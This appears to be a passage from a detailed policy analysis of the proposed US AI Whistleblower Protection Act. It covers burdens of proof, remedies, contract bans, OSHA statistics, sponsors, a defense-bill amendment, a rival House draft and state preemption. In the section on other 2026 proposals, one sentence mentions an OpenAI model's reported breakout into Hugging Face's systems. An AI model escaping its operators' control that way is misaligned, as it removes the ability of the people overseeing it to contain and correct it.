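The Supreme Court considered these burdens in *Murray v. UBS* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case. A jury had found that UBS unlawfully fired Trevor Murray for whistleblowing, but the Second Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the verdict because the jury did not have to find "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, according to the ABA Banking Journal. A worker therefore does not have to prove that her employer bore her ill will. A manager who likes the engineer but fires her because her report upset an important customer has still retaliated.

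The Court did not settle what "contributing factor" means. The trial judge had told the jury that it covered anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, UBS argued that this instruction let jurors rule against it because whistleblowing tends to lead to dismissal, without finding that it had done so in Murray's case. The appeals court agreed in February 2025, holding that a contributing factor "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision" (Claims Journal, 2025). Murray lost his $903,300 verdict and $1.77 million for legal bills, and the case went back to the trial judge.

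Murray argued in his second petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), that eight other circuits used the broader definition. UBS replied in its *Brief in Opposition* (2025) that the Court's own 2024 opinion had described a contributing factor as one with "a share in bringing about" the employer's action. The Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). An AI worker in New York would therefore face a stricter test than one in many other states. The stricter test could matter if her only evidence was suspicious timing, but it would hardly matter if a manager's email gave her report as a reason for firing her.

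The bill itself creates a larger uncertainty about whether the AIR21 burdens of proof would apply in court. It applies them to "a complaint filed with the Secretary of Labor", but its provisions on court actions cover juries and deadlines and do not mention burdens of proof. Sarbanes-Oxley has a separate sentence that applies the AIR21 burdens in court, which the AI bill and the Anti-Money Laundering Act both lack.

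A company could use the omission to argue that the engineer must meet a harder test in court. The bill forbids retaliation "because of" a report, and the company would say this requires her to prove that it would have kept her if she had not made one. She could answer that both routes enforce the same prohibition, and that Congress probably did not intend a claim to become harder to prove because the Labor Department was slow. Her argument is stronger, but she would have to choose between the department and a jury without knowing whether a judge would accept it. Gitau and colleagues list the burden of proof among the bill's strengths, but the easier burden is certain to apply only at the department. Borrowing the sentence from Sarbanes-Oxley would remove the doubt.

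### What the engineer would receive

A worker who wins must get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs. The department or court may add any other appropriate remedy. Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act, OSHA also allows damages for emotional distress, and pay in place of reinstatement when the worker and employer can no longer work together.

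If the engineer wins after 18 months and has earned nothing in the meantime, she has lost $450,000 in salary, which the bill doubles to $900,000. Earnings from another job would reduce the award. If she had worked elsewhere for the last 12 months at $200,000 a year, her back pay would fall to $250,000, or $500,000 after doubling.

The bill does not provide punitive damages. The National Whistleblower Center argues that double back pay serves a similar purpose and spares workers the very heavy burden of proving that they deserve punitive damages. Legal fees may matter as much as damages to someone deciding whether to sue, since Murray's were almost twice his verdict. If the engineer lost, she would have to pay her own lawyers unless they had agreed to work without a fee. The department could also make her pay up to $1,000 towards the company's fees, but only if her complaint was frivolous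 or in bad faith.

She is much less certain to recover the $600,000 of equity that would have vested during the 18 months. A court that considered the loss too speculative would award nothing for it. Her total before interest and costs would be $1.5 million if the court awarded the equity once, as compensatory damages, or $2.1 million if it treated the equity as back pay and doubled it.

Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows recovery of lost equity, but they warn that the case law is unsettled. In *Shah v. Skillz*, for example, a court held that stock options are not "wages". The engineer has some support from OSHA's practice, because OSHA can include bonuses, commissions and retirement contributions in back pay when there is evidence for them, and equity that vests on a fixed schedule is fairly similar. Valuing shares in a private company is a harder problem, especially if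 their value changes greatly during the case.

Gitau and colleagues would amend the bill to expressly add equity to the doubled back pay. They argue that a $600,000 payout means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, but a $2.1 million payout that included equity would also mean little to it. A better reason for the amendment is that equity may be more than half of what a worker loses, as it is for this engineer.

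### Contracts that discourage reports

Section 3(c) bars any contract or condition of employment from waiving or altering a worker's rights under the bill. An engineer who had signed a non-disclosure agreement could still make a protected disclosure and claim relief if the company punished her for it.

The ban extends to agreements that require arbitration, a private process without a jury, "prior to seeking relief". A company would have a weak argument that these words forbid arbitration only as a first step and still allow it to replace court, because replacing court would alter the worker's rights even more. Fisher Phillips also reads the bill as overriding arbitration agreements. But OSHA's *Anti-Money Laundering Act (AMLA)* shows that the earlier law has a separate sentence invalidating any agreement, made before a dispute, that requires arbitration of a claim, and Congress could copy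 that sentence into this bill.

Critics are more concerned about workers who never make a report. Sayidali and colleagues object that the ban on waivers helps only workers who have already spoken up. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reports even when courts would not enforce them, because employees do not know the agreements are unenforceable.

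Securities regulation addresses this problem through SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement, or any other means, to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation. The SEC can act against the agreement itself without showing that it silenced anyone. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

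Gitau and colleagues propose a similar ban for AI, covering any agreement that workers "could reasonably" understand as restricting protected reports. This would fill a gap in the bill, which only forbids punishing someone for a report. OpenAI threatened the equity of people who merely refused to sign its exit agreements, and someone in that position who had reported nothing would probably have no claim. Sayidali and colleagues propose making equity clawbacks an express form of retaliation, but for the same reason, this might not help unless it also covered a refusal to sign.

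Because the bill defines AI broadly, the ban would require many employers to revise their contracts, but adding a clear sentence that permits protected reports should usually be enough. Enforcement would rely on workers who have suffered retaliation to come forward, whereas the SEC can open a case on its own.

### Protection while the case is running

Gitau and colleagues also say that the bill provides relief only after a worker has won. They propose letting courts issue temporary orders, as a California law does, once there is reasonable cause to believe that an employer has retaliated.

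Under the AIR21 procedure, if OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that a company fired a worker in retaliation, it can order the company to reinstate her immediately, and the company's objections do not suspend reinstatement. OSHA describes immediate reinstatement as "the norm" when it finds a violation. If returning to work would be inadvisable, OSHA can instead order the company to pay her salary and benefits while she stays at home. An AI company worried about its secrets might well prefer this, but it would have no right to insist on it.

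Preliminary reinstatement has two weaknesses. The worker must wait for OSHA's finding, and federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the order if the company ignores it. OSHA maintains that they can, but acknowledges a 2006 Second Circuit decision that suggests otherwise. A temporary court order would avoid this dispute and could protect a worker whom the company had threatened but not yet dismissed. The amendment would therefore be useful, though it departs less from the existing bill than Gitau and colleagues suggest.

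Reinstatement may come too late for a foreign worker whose visa depends on the employer, because she may already have had to leave the country, and back pay could not make up for that. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of a visa petition in response to a report as retaliation, though the bill's ban on discriminating "in any other manner" probably covers this already. The more valuable part of their proposal would require the Department of Homeland Security to let the worker stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her claim is pending, if she made a credible showing that retaliation had put her immigration status at risk.

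The proposal would also create a presumption of retaliation whenever an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can rebut it. California has a similar rule. The presumption would add little at the start of an OSHA investigation, where close timing can already be enough. It would help more at a hearing, and most of all in court, where the bill leaves the burdens uncertain. But an employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could make a report to gain the presumption. Congress would also have to decide how much evidence an employer needs to rebut the presumption, because the proposal does not specify this.

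### Fines and prison

The bill requires a company to compensate the worker but imposes no separate penalty for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose fines for each violation of up to $10,000 for an individual and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation. A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined $50 million for dismissing the engineer, which would be a much stronger deterrent than her $900,000. But the bill covers employers in every industry, so a hospital group of the same size could face the same maximum fine for dismissing a worker who complained about its scheduling software. A revenue-based fine would be easier to justify if it applied only to large AI developers.

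Gitau and colleagues also propose criminal penalties. A manager who knowingly and wilfully retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger, which is the kind of report the bill is mainly meant to protect. Federal law already allows up to 10 years in prison for retaliating against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. That provision does not cover reports to Congress or reports about dangers that break no law. Gitau and colleagues expect their provision to work mainly as a deterrent, with few prosecutions.

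### How similar claims have fared

OSHA's statistics for fiscal years 2018 to 2023 show how often workers succeed under comparable laws. The table adds up the annual figures, which begin in 2021 for the Anti-Money Laundering Act.

| Outcome at the Labor Department | Sarbanes-Oxley | AIR21 | Anti-Money Laundering Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 9 (1%) | 13 (3%) | 0 |
| Settled | 156 (19%) | 81 (17%) | 3 (14%) |
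| Dismissed | 466 (58%) | 330 (68%) | 11 (52%) |
| Worker went to court | 89 (11%) | 0 | 0 |
| Worker withdrew | 83 (10%) | 60 (12%) | 7 (33%) |
| Total | 803 | 484 | 21 |

About one Sarbanes-Oxley complaint in five ended in a settlement or a finding for the worker. Settlements were far more common than findings, so for most workers who got anything, the law helped by strengthening their bargaining position. The figures do not show what happened to the 89 who went to court, or how many of the dismissed complaints deserved to succeed. The Anti-Money Laundering Act is the closest match to the bill, but its 21 cases are too few to support a conclusion.

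The early dismissals that Grassley and Leahy protested made up at least 62% of the first Sarbanes-Oxley cases. OSHA still dismissed 58% of cases between 2018 and 2023, after Congress had widened the law's coverage. The two percentages may be based on different ways of counting cases, but they suggest that broad coverage alone does not make claims succeed.

Poor investigations may have been part of the problem. A 2010 audit by the Labor Department's inspector general found that about 80% of OSHA's investigations under three whistleblower laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, lacked at least one essential element, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*.

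OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, when the agency accepted 3,352 complaints, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would move 38 of those staff to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department, which would handle every whistleblower law except the one on workplace safety. The laws it would handle produce about 30% of complaints, so at the 2025 rate the 38 staff would receive about 1,000 a year, not counting any from AI workers.

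## Supporters, competing versions and progress in Congress

AI workers cannot file such a complaint unless Congress enacts the protections. The bill has sponsors from both parties and the support of more than 20 advocacy groups, but a year after its introduction, the Senate committee responsible for it had taken no recorded action. In June 2026, similar protections appeared in an amendment to the annual defense bill and in a broad draft law on AI.

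### Sponsors and endorsements

According to the U.S. Congress's published record, Grassley's original cosponsors were the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has since joined them, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Obernolte's partner on the House companion bill is Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

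Gantt notes that whistleblower protections generally have support from both parties, and that more than thirty senators belong to the Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus. But caucus members don't have to support this bill, and only seven senators have sponsored or cosponsored it.

*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) lists six endorsements. Three came from groups that work on whistleblowing or fraud (the National Whistleblower Center, The Anti-Fraud Coalition and the Government Accountability Project) and three from groups that work on AI policy (Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI and the Center for AI Policy). Their reasons differed. Americans for Responsible Innovation stressed national security, The Anti-Fraud Coalition mentioned investors as well as safety, and the Center for AI Policy wanted the government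 to have accurate information about AI's dangers. Coons said that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do. Of these groups, the bill would help regulators most, because it protects reports to officials but not to outside researchers or the press.

Stephen Kohn, the National Whistleblower Center's chairman, called for immediate action on the day Grassley introduced the bill. He complained that companies were rushing unsafe technology to market at the expense of national security (Lee, 2025, *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers*). LawAI was more measured but also favourable, finding that the bill met almost all of its criteria for AI whistleblower legislation. It considered the protection for reports of dangers the most important.

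Encode AI supports the federal bill, although Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, defended the removal of contractors from California's SB 53, arguing that broad protection invites unfair use. The federal bill protects contractors and covers far more employers. Gandhi may have accepted a narrower law in California only to get one passed, but his argument applies to the federal bill too.

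### The letter to Senator Cassidy

On 10 June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in support of the bill. Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, chaired the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the signatories. They include five of the six first endorsers (all but the Center for AI Policy), technology policy groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology and Public Knowledge, the National Consumers League and the National Employment Law Project.

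The groups argued that insiders, rather than regulators, have consistently been among the first to warn about new technologies. They said engineers had exposed the release of powerful AI models without proper safeguards, and that former staff had revealed data on digital harms to young people. They wrote that many of these disclosures concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", which the bill's danger clause addresses.

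These examples show that disclosures are valuable, but the people in them spoke up without the bill's protection. The case for a new law depends more on people who stayed silent, who are harder to find. To show that such people exist, the groups relied on the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. It is direct evidence that insiders held back, though it comes from 13 people, most of them from one company.

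### Former laboratory staff and AI companies

Former laboratory staff did much to create the case for the bill, but their public statements are mostly about the problem rather than the bill itself. The "Right to Warn" signatories addressed their demands to companies, almost a year before the bill existed. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke at the National Whistleblower Center's National Whistleblower Day event in 2025. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* quotes his warning there that whoever controls extremely powerful AI could control the world. The quoted remarks support the general case for letting insiders speak, but they are not an endorsement of the bill.

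Neither list of supporters includes an AI developer or a business association. This does not show that companies oppose the bill, since a company may have no public position or may prefer to lobby in private. Fisher Phillips' warnings to employers about the bill's breadth are not evidence of any AI company's position either. When OpenAI gave an assurance in 2024 that its staff could approach any government agency, it was describing its own policy, and Grassley had not yet introduced the bill.

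### In committee since May 2025

The Senate referred the bill to Cassidy's committee on 15 May 2025, the day Grassley introduced it. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but he does not control the bill's schedule because it concerns employment and so went to Cassidy's committee instead. The usual next step would be a markup, a meeting where the committee amends the bill and votes on whether to send it to the full Senate. A chair can normally stop a bill by not scheduling a markup, without opposing the bill in public.

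In May 2026, BillTrack50 still listed the referral as the bill's last action. In September 2026, Smulison described both the bill and its House companion as pending in an article for the National Whistleblower Center. The record contains no reason for the delay. Most bills never leave committee, so inaction is weak evidence that the committee's members object to this one.

### The amendment to the annual defense bill

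On 24 June 2026 Grassley and Coons filed SA 6115, an amendment to S. 4784, the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than sixty years, so senators often try to attach measures that have stalled elsewhere. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

Filing an amendment does not adopt it. The Congressional Record (2026) describes SA 6115 as "intended to be proposed" and says the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which leaves it available for later consideration. The protections would still have to pass through several stages:

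1. A senator calls up the amendment on the floor, or the senators managing the defense bill include it in a package of agreed amendments.
2. The Senate adopts it, by a vote or without objection.
3. Negotiators from the House and Senate keep it in the final text.
4. Both chambers pass that text and the president signs it.

Negotiators can also add language that neither chamber has voted on separately, so a failure at the first or second stage need not be final. But competition for space is severe, with senators filing 541 amendments on 24 June alone. Grassley and Coons filed another amendment together that day, SA 6444. The Record's list does not give the subject of either amendment, so anyone tracing the AI provisions would need to check both.

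It is safer to treat the amendment as another way to pass the same proposal, with much the same strengths and gaps, than as a stronger version. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as "nearly identical" to the bill's, but say it strengthens the bill by covering contractors as well as employees and by providing meaningful remedies. The bill already covers independent contractors and provides reinstatement and double back pay, as the same three authors acknowledged a month earlier in their analysis with Gitau and colleagues.

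On 20 August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still expressing hope for a vote. As of 5 December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the Senate voted on the amendment or whether the final defense text includes its protections. Searching that text for the bill's term "AI violation" would be more reliable than searching for the amendment's number, because adopted language usually receives a new section number.

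### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act

The other route is a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, dated 2 June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers subjects from AI education to cybersecurity, and its whistleblower protections are in section 113. Much of that section follows the bill almost word for word, but it differs in what workers may report.

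| | The bill | Section 113 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Current and former employees and independent contractors | The same |
| Security lapses | Covered if they could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI | No separate protection |
| Breaches of law | Federal law, if related to AI or committed during AI work | Federal law related to AI, and possibly any other law |
| Dangers that break no law | Public health, public safety and national security, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Possibly public health and safety, whatever the company's response |
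| Recipients | Officials, law enforcement, Congress, and supervisors or others at work with authority to act | The same |
| Relief | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensatory damages | The same |

The word "possibly" appears twice because of a cross-reference in Section 113. The section defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law, but it also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law on federal employment. These paragraphs contain the main whistleblower protections for federal employees, including those for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

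If the cross-reference works for private employees, it solves several problems with the bill. Like a federal employee, an engineer would be protected if she warned her manager about a danger on the day she discovered it, reported a breach of state law, refused an order to break the law or helped a colleague with a complaint. Gitau and colleagues want much the same changes to the bill itself.

The two paragraphs describe disclosures by federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so an employer could argue in reply that a private engineer's report is never a disclosure "under" them. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the cross-reference with almost no effect. But under the opposite reading, the literal wording could protect a factory worker who reports a faulty boiler, because the cross-reference does not mention AI and section 113 applies to employers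 in every industry. A court might use the section's heading, which refers to "AI whistleblowers", to avoid that result.

Congress could remove both doubts by writing the danger standard into section 113 itself, as the bill does. For now the bill's protection is more certain, though section 113's might turn out to be broader. Section 113 is also clearly weaker on security. If an engineer finds a new model's weights on an exposed server and no federal law has been broken, the bill protects her report. Under section 113 she would need to show that she reasonably believed the lapse endangered public health or safety. That might be easy if the model can plan an attack on a water system, but harder if the main worry is that a foreign government could copy it. The federal employees' standard does not mention national security.

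Other parts of the draft would give workers more breaches of federal law to report. Section 112 would require outside audits of "large frontier developers", which the draft defines by the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. A developer that made a material misrepresentation in its report to the government after an audit could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. An employee who exposed the misrepresentation would be reporting a breach of federal law, so they would not have to prove any danger. Section 112 would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, while Section 113 has no expiry date.

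The audits would also partly fill the gap for outside evaluators. If a licensed auditing organisation determined that a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Attorney General within seven days. But an individual auditor would still have no claim against a developer that did not pay her, because section 113, like the bill, defines "employer" by payment.

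The procedure for claims is also nearly the same and has the same defects. Section 113 repeats the confusing time limits for suing, and it expressly applies the AIR21 burdens of proof only to complaints filed with the Labor Department.

### A three-year override of state AI laws

Unlike the bill, the draft would restrict state law. Section 121 would bar states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. It would not affect generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, or laws on what happens once a model is deployed.

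General whistleblower laws would therefore survive, including section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code and section 740 of New York's Labor Law. SB 53 would be at much greater risk. The draft's definition of development includes evaluating a model before deployment and deciding whether it is safe enough to release, and parts of SB 53 cover those activities. SB 53's rules against retaliation might survive as employment rules, but a company could argue that they belong to a law aimed at AI development.

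For most employees in California, the larger loss would be the duties that SB 53 created, because section 1102.5 protects employees who report breaches of them. The draft would partly replace these duties with federal ones, and section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal breaches. A California contractor would probably gain overall, since neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers contractors. An employee in New York would keep the state's protection for reports of dangers and gain a federal claim. Most individual whistleblowers would therefore have little reason to reject section 113 because of the override, though groups that value state regulation for its own sake have more reason to do so.

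Gitau and colleagues list a letter of 2 December 2025 in which a coalition of whistleblower groups supported the bill and opposed federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. LawAI notes that Obernolte, the bill's House sponsor, was also the driving force behind a controversial provision to preempt state AI laws in the Republicans' 2025 budget bill. His draft combines whistleblower protections with preemption, so a member of Congress who wanted only the protections would do better to support the bill or the defense amendment.

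### Other federal proposals in 2026

Part of the draft soon became a separate bill. On 23 July 2026, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the FRONTIER Act had been introduced. The bill draws on the Great American AI Act and would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, was seeking a markup in September. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, in response to the OpenAI model's breakout into Hugging Face's systems.

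It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act includes section 113. Four weeks after the act was introduced, Sayidali and colleagues discussed the federal AI proposals with whistleblower protections and named only the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the defense amendment and the Great American AI Act. This suggests that the FRONTIER Act omits the section, but does not prove it. They still called the Great American AI Act a draft on 20 August 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether its sponsors had formally introduced the whole measure by 5 December.

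Congress had no shortage of other AI proposals that autumn. By mid-September members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Three proposals from early October deal with neighbouring problems:

- A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported.
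- A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
- The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI, which Law360 also reported.

The published summaries of these three proposals do not mention whistleblowers, but the full texts might include protections for them. The proposals therefore cannot be counted either as other ways to enact the bill's protections or as rejections of the bill.

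The AI bill is easy to confuse with S. 4631, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026, which concerns people who work for government contractors and has moved much further through Congress. The Senate passed S. 4631 on 21 May 2026, according to congress.wiki (2026), and Newsroom America reported that it was on the House floor list for 30 November. Because it amends the law protecting employees of defense contractors, it might help an AI company's staff if the company works for the Defense Department. It would not create a general protection for AI workers, and its progress is not evidence of progress on the AI bill.

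### The deadline in January 2027

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. If S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 lapse, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where they will receive new numbers and committee referrals. Cosponsors will have to sign up again. Grassley's term runs until January 2029, so he could reintroduce the Senate bill himself.

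The protections could still become law before the deadline if they are in the defense bill that Congress passes and the president signs. If the final text omits them, SA 6115 will have no further effect, and Grassley and Coons would need to file a new amendment to a later bill.
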